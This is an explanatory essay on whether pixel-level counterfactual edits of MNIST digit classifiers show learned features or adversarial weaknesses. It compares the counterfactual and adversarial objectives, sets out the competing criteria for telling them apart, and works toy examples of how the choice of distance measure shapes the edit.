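# Do pixel-level counterfactual edits reveal what an image classifier has learned, or only its adversarial weaknesses?

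## Background: classifiers, counterfactual edits and adversarial examples

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is an image edited until the classifier assigns it to a different class. The difference between the original and the edited image is meant to show what the classifier relies on. In medical imaging, for example, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) counts any image that changes the classification as a counterfactual and judges its quality by how close it stays to the original. Editing pixels directly in this way also produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier mislabels them although a person would still give the original label. An edit that changes the classification may therefore reflect something the classifier has learned about the two classes, or it may only expose an adversarial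 weakness.

### From pixels to a class

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a grey-scale picture of *h* by *w* pixels is a vector *x* with *hw* entries, each a brightness between 0 and 1. A neural network passes this vector through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer yields one number per class. These raw class scores are the logits, and they can take any size and either sign. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into probabilities:

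$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the classifier's label is the class with the largest result. The results depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for 9 is 3 higher than the logit for 4, the probability of 9 is $e^3$, or about 20, times the probability of 4, whatever the other logits are. Although these results are called probabilities, the formula does not guarantee that a classifier with an output of 99 per cent is right 99 times in a hundred, least of all on an edited image unlike anything in its training data.

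Once training has fixed the weights, the gradient of a score with respect to the input gives the rate at which the score changes as each pixel is brightened. An entry of 2 means that brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. These rates hold only near the current image, because the non-linear layers make them shift as the image changes. Neural-network software computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the layers. Someone who can only query the classifier has to estimate it by nudging every pixel up and then down, which takes 1,568 classifier calls for a single gradient on a 28 by 28 image (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019, *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*).

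The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the highest-scoring class changes. Between 9 and 4, it consists of the images whose logits for 9 and 4 are equal and exceed all the others. The boundary is flat for a linear classifier but bends for a deep network. Any edit that changes the classifier's prediction from 9 to 4 has to cross the decision boundary. The class predicted for the original image, here 9, is the source class, and 4 is the target class.

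### Handwritten digits as the test case

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 grey-scale images of digits handwritten by US Census Bureau employees and high-school students, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image measures 28 by 28 pixels (784 pixels) and belongs to one of ten classes. The makers scaled every digit to fit a smaller box and centred it in the frame, so a classifier has to rely mostly on the shape of the strokes rather than their size or position. Classifying the digits is no longer hard. The convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image) in *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reached a test accuracy of about 99.4 per cent.

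MNIST is useful here because readers need no special expertise to judge whether an edited 9 has become a 4. For many pairs of digits, they can also name the stroke that should matter and compare the edit with it. Dhurandhar and colleagues searched for the smallest additions of ink that would change their network's answer. A horizontal line at the top turned a 4 into a 9, and a short line at the top turned a 3 into a 5. Two features of the method helped produce these strokes. The search could add ink but not remove it, and a second network, trained to compress and redraw digits, made the line on the 4 much more pronounced than it was without that network.

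Digits are also easy to work with. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, calls them the classical use case in image classification, small enough for fast searches and thoroughly studied. But MNIST digits are white strokes on black, without the background, texture or lighting that a classifier can exploit in photographs, so a finding on MNIST may not carry over to photographs.

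### Two objectives, nearly one formula

The counterfactual objective comes from work on automated decisions about people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations that a rejected loan applicant could use, such as the income at which the bank's system would have approved the loan. They borrowed from philosophy the idea of the closest possible world in which the outcome is different, and turned it into a search for a new input *x′* near the original *x*:

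$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term is a loss that shrinks as the classifier's output $f_w(x')$ approaches the desired output *y′*. The term *d* is a distance that keeps the new input near the old one. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms, and in practice Wachter and colleagues raise it step by step until the output is close enough to the target. The search changes the input while keeping the weights *w* fixed, whereas training changes the weights to fit the data. The same optimisers can generally be used for both.

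For *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature normally varies, and adding up the results. Changes to features that vary widely then count for less. This weighting suits a table of incomes and grades better than MNIST digits, because many MNIST pixels are black in more than half of all images. Their median absolute deviation is therefore zero, and the formula would divide by it. Dhurandhar and colleagues and Van Looveren and Klaise both use an unweighted mixture of distances instead.

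Four years before, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had written down the adversarial objective. They asked for the smallest change *r* that makes the classifier *f* give a chosen label *l*:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps all *m* pixels within the allowed brightness range. The exact problem is hard to solve, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised $c|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r, l)$ and tried different values of *c*. This objective adds a distance to a loss that favours the target label *l*, with the weight *c* on the distance rather than the loss.

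Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name". They objected to the distance measures used in the adversarial literature, which tend to favour small changes to many variables. They also warned that the resulting images seem to fall slightly outside the space of real images, and wanted more research before anyone relied on counterfactuals for such data. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, treat the objectives for counterfactuals and adversarial examples as formally equivalent. They locate the difference in the inputs, because a single pixel, unlike an applicant's income, means almost nothing to anybody. The exact distinction is still disputed, as Freiesleben emphasises whether the classifier's new answer is wrong, while *Counterfactual Training* (2026) emphasises whether the change is imperceptible.

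The result of either formula depends heavily on the choice of distance. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one pixel.

Suppose one edit erases a stroke of twelve fully white pixels, and another shifts all 784 pixels by 0.05. Erasing the stroke gives an L1 distance of 12, an L2 distance of about 3.5 and an L-infinity distance of 1, while the faint shift gives about 39, 1.4 and 0.05. The erased stroke is therefore the smaller edit under L1, but the faint shift is smaller under L2 and L-infinity. This is part of the reason the smallest edit is seldom recognisable. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

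### A missing stroke or a faint speckle

An edit that makes a classifier label a 9 as a 4 may remove the stroke that closes the loop at the top, leaving the open shape that many people write for a 4. It may instead add only a faint speckle, so that the picture still shows the same 9. The classifier can be equally confident that each edited image is a 4.

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) give a real example of this in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They trained a simple network on MNIST, with no protection against adversarial examples, and used three methods to edit a single 9 into a 7. The network assigned all three results a very high probability of being a 7. The first method used the objective of Wachter and colleagues to adjust pixel values directly, with no model of what realistic images look like, and gave a picture almost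 indistinguishable from the original. The second altered pixels greedily until the network was confident, and gave something that looked like an adversarial example. The third, a latent search, adjusted the internal code of an image generator, which then drew a much more believable 7.

Some edits fall between counterfactual edits and adversarial examples. Van Looveren and Klaise show a sparsely edited 5 that their classifier labels as a 3, although it still looks like a 5.

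Szegedy and colleagues found that a digit classifier was far more sensitive to optimised speckle than to random noise. The network, which had two hidden layers of 200 units, misread only 1.54 per cent of test digits. Optimised changes averaging 0.065 per pixel (as a root mean square) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, whereas random noise at 0.3, more than four times as strong, caused errors on only 4.3 per cent. In a demonstration with noise at 1.0, the digits were hardly readable, but about half still got the right label. General fragility therefore does not seem to explain why speckled edits work, but these results leave open whether the network's sensitivity to them amounts to having learned something.

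### What "reveals a learned feature" can mean

Much of the disagreement over pixel edits arises because people mean different things when they say that an edit reveals a learned feature. They may mean that the classifier's output depends on the pattern in the edit, that the pattern predicts the class in real data, or that a person recognises the pattern as part of what makes a digit, for example, a 4.

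Dependence is the easiest to establish. Any successful edit shows it in a weak form, that adding a particular pattern to a particular image changes the label. The edit alone does not show that the pattern would change the labels of other images, or that every part of the pattern was needed.

Prediction has a precise definition, from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They treat a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and unit variance. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful to degree ρ if, on average over real data,

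$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0.$$

Let +1 stand for 4 and −1 for 9, and let *f* measure how dark the gap at the top of the digit is. Open-topped 4s score high and 9s score low, so the feature is useful. A useful feature is also robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ from some permitted set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

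If the permitted perturbations are faint, they cannot fill the gap at the top of a 4, so the gap should count as a robust feature. A pattern spread thinly over hundreds of pixels might predict the class just as well, but a perturbation too faint to notice could reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust. Their definitions of usefulness and robustness do not refer to human vision.

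Recognition depends on people, and no property of the classifier or the data can substitute for it. People must also recognize the edit as part of the class, not just notice it. Suppose every 4 in a training set had a white dot in the corner. A classifier could use the dot as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the class. An edit that added the dot would be clearly visible, but nobody would take it for part of a 4.

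*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial examples that exploit irregular blind spots in one particular set of trained weights. The classifier's output depends on these patterns even though they don't predict the class. Non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues define them, also affect the output and do predict the class, but people don't recognize them. Latent searches can fail in the opposite way, by changing features that people recognize but the classifier doesn't use. A generator that redraws a 9 as a convincing 4 may straighten the stem and alter the slant as well as open the loop, because real 4s look like that, while the classifier responds to only one of these changes. Such an edit scores well on realism (how closely it resembles real images of the target class) but less well on faithfulness (how accurately it reflects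 what the classifier responds to). Altmeyer and colleagues question the faithfulness of their believable 7 for this reason.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) took adversarial examples to suggest that even very accurate classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. That inference is reasonable if a concept has to be one that people share. Ilyas and colleagues reply, in effect, that training rewards accuracy, whether or not the classifier uses such concepts, so it does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over any other pattern that predicts equally well. On their view, a speckle that looks meaningless could still accurately show something the classifier learned from the data.

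## What separates a counterfactual edit from an adversarial example

The counterfactual and adversarial objectives are so similar that an explanation method and an attack can return the same edit. Whether that edit is a counterfactual or an adversarial example then has to depend on the edited image, the data or how people interpret the result, rather than on the search that produced it.

### When an explanation method and an attack agree

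In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) worked out when counterfactual searches and adversarial attacks agree. They compared Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's counterfactual search with two attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises a distance plus *c* times a loss. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps just far enough to reach the boundary of that approximation.

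To get exact solutions, they assumed that the score is linear near the original input, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, where *w* is the gradient. For a 9 that should become a 4, *f* could be the logit for 4 minus the logit for 9, which puts the boundary at zero. The counterfactual search minimises $(f(x')-s)^2 + \lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2$, where *s* is the target score and λ here weights the distance. Its solution is the edit

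$$\delta = m\,(ww^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}w = \frac{m}{\lambda + \|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad m = s - f(x).$$

In the same setting, the Carlini and Wagner edit is $c\,w$ and the DeepFool edit is $-f(x)\,w/\|w\|_2^2$. All three edits move the input along the gradient and differ only in size. As λ approaches zero, the counterfactual edit coincides with the Carlini and Wagner edit if $c = m/\|w\|_2^2$, and with the DeepFool edit if $s = 0$.

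Suppose an image of a 9 has a score of −3 and the gradient has length 2. DeepFool moves the image by an L2 distance of 1.5, exactly to the boundary. With *s* = 0 and λ = 1, the counterfactual search moves it by 1.2 and stops at a score of −0.6, where the classifier still classifies the image as a 9. Lowering λ brings the search's endpoint closer to the boundary.

For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues derived an upper bound on the distance between the counterfactual and the Carlini and Wagner result:

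$$\|x_{\text{CF}} - x_{\text{CW}}\|_p \le \left\| \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{ww^\top}{\lambda + \|w\|_2^2}\right)(s - f(x)) - cI \right\|_p \|w\|_p$$

The bound for DeepFool has $-f(x)/\|w\|_2^2$ in place of *c*. Both bounds tend to be tighter when the original score is near the target and the gradient is small. They are of little use when λ is very small, because the factor 1/λ makes them grow without limit even where the edits converge.

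Counterfactual and adversarial methods also agree when they search a generator's internal codes. C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, and the natural adversarial example attack both look for the smallest change to the code that changes the classifier's prediction. Their objectives are identical if they share the generator and the network that encodes the original, and no feature has to stay fixed. Their results can differ because each method samples codes within its own radius. The difference is at most $L(r_1 + r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the radii at which the two methods succeed and $L$ bounds how fast the generator's output changes with its code.

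Pawelczyk and colleagues then ran the methods on tabular data about 48,842 adults and their incomes, 10,000 defendants and 1,000 credit applicants. They measured the distances between the edited records and how similarly two methods ranked the features by the amount they changed. No distance exceeded its bound. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, the ranking from the gradient-based counterfactual search had an average correlation of 0.97 with DeepFool's and 0.93 with Carlini and Wagner's, but only 0.71 with the latent attack's. C-CHVAE's ranking had a correlation of 1.00 with the latent attack's and about 0.66 with the other two. On these data, whether a method used a generator affected its edits more than whether it was designed to produce counterfactuals or adversarial examples.

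Pawelczyk and colleagues did not use image data or test whether a person would give the edited record a new label. They count an output as adversarial because an attack produced it. Whether it is adversarial in any stronger sense depends on criteria that are not part of the search.

### Four edited digits

Four cases help compare the proposed criteria. The closed 4 is an open-topped 4 with a stroke added across the top, so people and the classifier now both identify it as a 9. The speckled 9 looks unedited, but the classifier labels it a 4. The split shape is a 9 with its loop partly opened. The classifier labels it a 4, while half of readers see a 4 and half see a 9. The dotted 9 is an ordinary 9 with a dot added in the corner. A classifier that has learned the dot as a shortcut for 4 labels it a 4, but people still see a 9.

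### Whether the new answer is wrong

Freiesleben draws the main line at the true label. For a classifier *f*, an original input *x* and a distance *d*, the definitions are:

- An alternative is any input *x′* for which $f(x') \neq f(x)$.
- A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from *x*.
- An adversarial is an alternative that lies within a chosen distance ε of *x* and that *f* misclassifies, so that $d(x', x) < \varepsilon$ and $f(x') \neq y_{x',\text{true}}$.

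The true label usually comes from experts who read the edited image. It cannot be the digit the writer meant, because then a 4 whose top has been closed would still count as a 4, and whenever an edit changed the classifier's correct answer, the new answer would count as an error.

By this test the closed 4 is not adversarial, because 9 is now the right answer. The speckled 9 and the dotted 9 are both adversarial if ε is large enough to include them. The split shape cannot be adversarial, since Freiesleben holds that an input on which experts disagree has no true label. But the definition sets no threshold for disagreement, so it is unclear whether a shape that nine readers in ten call a 9 has a true label.

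Freiesleben supports the distinction by imagining a perfect classifier, which gives the right answer for every input that has one. It would have no adversarial examples because it never errs, but it would still have counterfactuals, since a search could start from a 3 and find a similar-looking 9. This shows that the two concepts differ. However, the nearest image that such a classifier calls a 9 would probably be a borderline shape with no true label, like the split shape, and might not explain much.

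Counterfactual edits and adversarial examples overlap for ordinary classifiers, since the nearest input that gets a different label may also be misclassified. Freiesleben thinks this is likely for images. Training images occupy a tiny part of pixel space and the classes lie far apart, so the nearest input with a different label is probably unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Tabular data has fewer variables with simpler dependencies, and the distance measures people use for it favour changing only a few variables. The same search therefore tends to produce usable explanations for loan applications but misclassified images for digits.

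### How close the edit has to be

Freiesleben also separates the two concepts by how close the altered input must be to the original. An attacker can use any misclassified input that is close enough, and may prefer one well past the decision boundary because it is more likely to fool other classifiers too. A counterfactual has to be as close as possible, or it may include changes that made no difference. Suppose a bank would accept either of two altered versions of a loan application, and the only difference between them is that the more distant one also changes the applicant's gender from female to male. An applicant who saw only that version would wrongly conclude that gender had mattered. An edit that closed the top of a 4 and also lengthened its stem could mislead in the same way.

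This requirement is awkward for digits if applied strictly, because on an ordinary network a faint speckle can change the classification at a smaller L2 distance than a new stroke. The speckled 9 may then be a true counterfactual, and the closed 4 only an alternative. Freiesleben considers closeness less essential than misclassification and accepts that a more distant alternative may still explain something.

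A better distance measure might not solve the problem. People see almost no difference between the speckled 9 and the original, so the speckle should also count as a very small change under a measure that matched human perception. Freiesleben makes this point about adversarial images in general, and concludes that poor distance measures are only part of the cause, and that classifiers have also not learned the robust concepts that people use.

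### Noticing the change and naming it

Requiring adversarial changes to be imperceptible would exclude many images that researchers call adversarial. One example in Freiesleben is a 0 with visible stray dots around it, which a network classifies as a 5. Under this criterion, only the speckled 9 would be adversarial, because anyone can see the new stroke, the half-open loop and the dot. Visibility also depends on how the image is displayed. Multiplying the speckle by ten for display would make it obvious without changing what the classifier responded to.

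Wachter and colleagues distinguished adversarial examples from counterfactuals by their unsuitable distance measures and unreal images, but Browne and Swift reject both grounds. Requiring sparser edits would not be enough to separate the two, since Su and colleagues made a network misclassify most images by changing a single pixel in each. Browne and Swift grant that such carefully structured noise is unlikely to arise by chance, but reply that adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed with a poor camera, and that people encounter manipulated images anyway.

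On this account, adversarial examples lack semantics, the relation between a sign and what it stands for. Single pixels have almost none, because the factors that people care about are spread across many pixels. An edit therefore explains a decision only if its terms mean something to the recipient. Those terms need not be good reasons for the decision. A counterfactual showing that race or gender was the deciding factor in hiring still explains the decision, even if it mainly gives grounds for disregarding that decision.

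Freiesleben replies that the meaning of the input variables cannot separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples. Researchers have built adversarial examples for tables with meaningful columns, and others have produced apparently meaningful counterfactuals for images. Dhurandhar and colleagues, for example, turned a 4 into a 9 with a horizontal line, a pixel edit that people can understand. The criterion works better if it applies to the whole edit. "A dot in the corner" is a clear description, although no pixel in the dot means anything alone. By this criterion, the edits in the closed 4, the split shape and the dotted 9 are meaningful, but the edit in the speckled 9 is not.

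Asking whether people can name an edit tests what they can understand from it, but a classifier may have learned patterns for which people have no words. The non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues would fail this test even though they predict the class. Browne and Swift hope that a classifier's hidden layers might supply the missing vocabulary. In their hypothetical example, the classifier would have labeled an image a car rather than a building if a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps had been more active. They admit that neurons with such clear meanings seem to be the exception, and mention one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

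*Explainable AI (XAI)*, in Communications of the ACM, takes their slogan, "there can be no explanation without semantics", much further. It argues that nobody can ever explain a neural network, because countless combinations of inputs and weights give the same output and a meaning cannot be recovered from that output. Testing a counterfactual edit does not require recovering a meaning. Running the classifier on the original and edited images shows whether the edit changed the answer, even if the edit is hard to describe.

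### A path to real examples

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, look to the training data instead of human readers. Their worry is that a classifier has to give some answer even in regions where it had no training examples, and a search may stop in such a region. A physician, they argue, would get nothing from an explanation that no medical case supports, and it could be dangerous. They call a counterfactual *e* justified if a continuous path links it to a correctly classified training example *a* of the same predicted class without crossing the decision boundary:

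$$h(0) = a, \quad h(1) = e, \quad f(h(t)) = f(e) \text{ for all } t \in [0,1].$$

In practice, they replace the path with a chain of points, each less than a small distance ε from the next, and check the classifier's prediction at every point.

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues point out in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) that even when an edited input lies close to a training example, a strip of inputs that the classifier assigns to another class can separate the two.

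To estimate the risk, Laugel and colleagues sampled the neighbourhood of each test case, out to the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. They grouped samples that could be linked by chains, then widened the area to see whether each group reached a training example. Across four small datasets, mostly with random forests of 200 decision trees, between 29 and 81 per cent of test cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. They then tried three existing explanation methods on the cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63 and 100 per cent of the results were justified, depending on the method and dataset.

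Laugel, Lesot and colleagues found in *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* (2019) that explanation methods can reduce the risk by searching less locally. This means accepting a larger edit, which conflicts with the demand for closeness.

The path test may exclude almost nothing for image classifiers. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for paths in CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Their algorithm tried a straight line between two images with the same predicted class. If the line left the class region, the algorithm moved its midpoint back inside and repeated the process on each half. It found a path for all 1,000 pairs of ordinary images, all 1,000 pairs of an ordinary image and an adversarial one from another class, and all 1,000 pairs of an ordinary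 image and perturbed random noise.

If digit classifiers behave similarly, the speckled 9 is as justified as the closed 4. Laugel and colleagues report early signs that adversarial examples satisfy their definition. Theory also gives a reason to expect this in some networks. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that certain networks with no hidden layer wider than the input can form only connected class regions. The proof requires a strictly increasing activation function, so it does not cover the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The general question is still open. *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* (2023) found curved paths between inputs where straight ones failed, but calls for further experiments on whether every pair of inputs in a class is connected.

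The dotted 9 passes for a different reason. If the classifier outputs 4 whenever the dot is present, anyone can keep the dot in place and gradually change the 9 into a dotted 4 from the training set without changing the output. The path correctly links the edit to the training data, but the classifier learned a shortcut from that data.

### When a wrong answer explains the classifier

The criteria classify the four digits as follows. The path test entries assume that digit classifiers have connected class regions, as CaffeNet appears to.

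| Criterion | Closed 4 | Speckled 9 | Split shape | Dotted 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label (Freiesleben) | Not adversarial | Adversarial | Not adversarial, no true label | Adversarial |
| Smallest possible edit (Freiesleben) | Probably not a counterfactual | Counterfactual if no smaller edit works | Probably not a counterfactual | Depends on the distance |
| Imperceptibility | Not adversarial | Adversarial | Not adversarial | Not adversarial |
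| Change that people can name (Browne and Swift) | Explanation | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation |
| Path to a training example (Laugel and colleagues) | Justified | Justified | Justified | Justified |

The dotted 9 is the most instructive disagreement. It is adversarial by the true-label test, because a dot does not turn a 9 into a 4. It also supports the correct explanation that the classifier would have answered 4 if the image had contained a dot in the corner. An engineer who saw that edit would know what had gone wrong in training.

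Freiesleben describes a similar case in lending. A bank's system has learned from past loans that customers with more pets tend to repay, and an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. Freiesleben presents this as an adversarial example because the false claim doesn't change her ability to repay. Yet the edit accurately shows that the system uses the number of pets to decide who gets a loan.

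The two verdicts are compatible. Freiesleben distinguishes changes to a model's input that alter its output from changes in the world that alter the real outcome. Adding the dot changes the classifier's answer but not the digit on the page, so the edit correctly explains the classifier's behavior while giving a false account of what makes a digit a 4. For debugging, Freiesleben counts misclassification as a desirable property in a counterfactual. Finding a shortcut the classifier has learned requires an edited image that the classifier and human readers label differently, and experiments with deliberately planted marks depend on such disagreements.

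An edit can pass the true-label test without showing which feature the classifier used. The classifier is right to call the closed 4 a 9, but it may have responded to the extra ink near the top rather than to the closed loop. Drawing the same amount of ink elsewhere near the top, without closing the loop, would help distinguish these possibilities.

An edit labeled "adversarial" can therefore still reveal something about what the model has learned. The label means that the classifier's answer differs from the one people would give, but it does not identify the pattern that caused the difference. For the dotted 9, that pattern is easy to see and to trace to the training data. We would have to examine the speckle on the other 9 to determine whether its pattern also comes from the data.

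## How the pixel search works and why its smallest edits rarely look like digits

A pixel search balances the probability of the target class against the distance from the original image, and neither measure depends on whether the result looks like a digit. A speckled 9 that the classifier labels a 4 can therefore score very well, and such results are likely with an ordinary classifier.

### One search, step by step

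Alibi, an open-source library of explanation methods from the company Seldon, includes a pixel search that loosely follows *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. According to Seldon's *CF*, the search minimises

$$L(x' \mid x) = \bigl(f_t(x') - p_t\bigr)^2 + \lambda \,\|x' - x\|_1,$$

where $f_t(x')$ is the probability of the target class *t* and $p_t$ is the desired probability, usually 1. Here λ multiplies the distance rather than the loss, so a larger λ produces a smaller edit. With the default settings in Seldon's *alibi.explainers.counterfactual*, a run goes like this:

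1. Start from a copy of the original image, so that the distance is zero.
2. Run the classifier on the current image and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
4. Move every pixel a small step against its gradient. The step size starts at 0.1 and shrinks during the round.
5. Clip any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted grey level.
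6. Repeat up to 1,000 times, keeping every image whose target probability is within 0.05 of 1. End the round early after 50 successes or 50 failures in a row.
7. Change λ and run another round, up to ten in all.

The first rounds lower λ from 0.1 in large steps to find the range in which the search succeeds. Later rounds repeatedly halve that range to find the largest λ that still works. Alibi then returns the successful image closest to the original. The default pixel range is −10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, so clipping has no effect on a digit unless the user enters the actual range of grey levels.

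With $p_t = 1$ and plain gradient descent, a step of size η changes pixel *i* by

$$\eta\left[\,2\,(1 - f_t)\,\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x'_i} \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(x'_i - x_i)\right].$$

The first term pushes the pixel in the direction that raises the target probability, and the second pulls it back towards its original value. Suppose the current probability of a 4 is 0.10 and λ is 0.1. If brightening a pixel raises the probability at a rate of 0.5, the push is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, which exceeds the pull of 0.1. At a rate of 0.05, the push is only 0.09, so the pixel returns to its original value. The L1 distance therefore removes weak contributions. A squared L2 distance pulls in proportion to the change, so its pull on a tiny change is close to zero, and even a weakly useful pixel keeps some of its change.

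The push fades as the target probability approaches 1. Suppose only two classes are in contention and a pixel shifts the difference between their logits at a rate of 1. At a target probability of 0.99, the push on that pixel is about 0.0002, and λ can be no larger than that if the search is to settle there. The push is just as weak when the target probability starts very close to zero, which can stall the search.

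Seldon's *Counterfactual Instances on MNIST* describes a search on a convolutional network with a test accuracy of 98.7 per cent. The search started from an image of a 7 and had to find one that the network assigned to any other class with a probability of at least 0.99. If only two classes have non-negligible probability, the target logit must exceed the other by about 4.6, so the edit has to go well past the decision boundary. The search returned an image that the network labelled a 9 with a probability of 0.992. Seldon notes that the first rounds typically find images unlike the real data, while later rounds find sparser edits that are easier to interpret.

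Seldon then set 1 as the target. The network gave the new image a 0.9999 probability of being a 1, and the edit had mostly removed the top of the 7. A person can easily describe that change, and it makes sense for this dataset, which contains many slanted 1s. So plain pixel search can produce a meaningful edit, at least for this image and this pair of digits. But Seldon warns that the smallest edit that changes the prediction may be too small for the human eye to interpret.

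### A linear classifier with faint background weights

A made-up example shows where such edits come from. Suppose a linear score decides between 9 and 4. Ten pixels lie on the stroke that distinguishes the two digits, and each has a weight of 1. The other 774 pixels have weights of either 0.2 or -0.2. The score must rise by 4 to change the classifier's answer from 9 to 4. We ignore clipping for now.

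As with DeepFool, the smallest L2 edit to a linear score is a multiple of the weight vector *w*. The squared length of *w* is 10 × 1 + 774 × 0.04 = 40.96, so the edit is

$$\delta = \frac{4}{40.96}\,w, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \frac{4}{6.4} = 0.625.$$

The smallest edit moves each stroke pixel by about 0.10 and each of the others by about 0.02. A change of 0.02 is invisible, but the 774 background pixels together account for 76 per cent of the rise in the score. An edit confined to the ten stroke pixels has to move each by 0.4 to produce the same rise, and its L2 length is 1.26, about twice that of the smallest edit.

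Minimising L1 distance gives the opposite result. Each unit of change raises the score by at most the largest weight, which is 1, so raising the score by the required 4 takes an L1 length of at least 4. Only edits to stroke pixels reach that minimum, for example by changing four of them by 1. The faint L2 solution has an L1 length of about 16. Minimising L-infinity distance puts even more of the change in the background than L2 does, because once one pixel has changed, changing all the others by the same amount doesn't increase the distance.

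| Edit that raises the score by 4 | Change per stroke pixel | Change per background pixel | L1 | L2 | Share of effect from background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest under L2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 16.1 | 0.625 | 76% |
| Smallest under L2, stroke only | 0.40 | 0 | 4 | 1.26 | 0% |
| Smallest under L1 (one of many) | 1 on four pixels | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0% |
| Smallest under L-infinity | 0.024 | 0.024 | 19.0 | 0.68 | 94% |

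The classifier is the same in every row, so the distance measure alone determines whether the edit looks like a change to a stroke or like faint noise. Most of the background in a real digit is already black and cannot get darker, so clipping reduces this difference, but it does not remove it. If clipping blocked changes to half of the background pixels, the smallest L2 edit would have a length of 0.79, and the background would still supply 61 per cent of the effect.

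The faint edit is also faithful, since the classifier uses those 774 weights and the edit changes every pixel in proportion to its weight. The four-pixel edit is easier to read but doesn't show that the background matters. It falls on the stroke only because the stroke has the largest weights. If one background pixel had a weight of 1.1, the smallest L1 edit would change that pixel first, and the result would include an isolated dot. Neither edit shows whether the background weights correspond to anything in real digits, which depends on how training produced them.

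*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports a similar case with a real linear classifier (logistic regression), which misclassified 1.6 per cent of images when telling 3s from 7s. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of its weight raised the error rate to 99 per cent. For a linear model this is the most damaging change of that size, yet people could not readily see that the pattern had anything to do with 3s and 7s. The reason is the same sum as in the bottom row of the table. If *n* pixels have weights of average size *m*, shifting each by ε changes the score by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel moves further.

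### Exact edits on decision trees

Deep networks are not linear, and gradient descent on them is not guaranteed to find the smallest edit, so the speckle might be a failure of the optimiser. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021) tested a classifier for which they could compute the smallest edit exactly.

A decision tree sends an image through a series of yes-or-no splits until it reaches a leaf, which carries a class label. In an oblique tree, each split computes a weighted sum of all the pixels, $w_i^\top x + b_i$, and sends the image right if the result is zero or more and left otherwise. The images that reach a given leaf therefore form a region with flat sides. Solvers can find the exact point in such a region that is closest to the original image, using a quadratic program for squared L2 distance and a linear program for L1. Carreira-Perpiñán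 and Hada did this for every leaf with the target label and kept the closest result, so no other image that the tree assigns to the target class can be closer.

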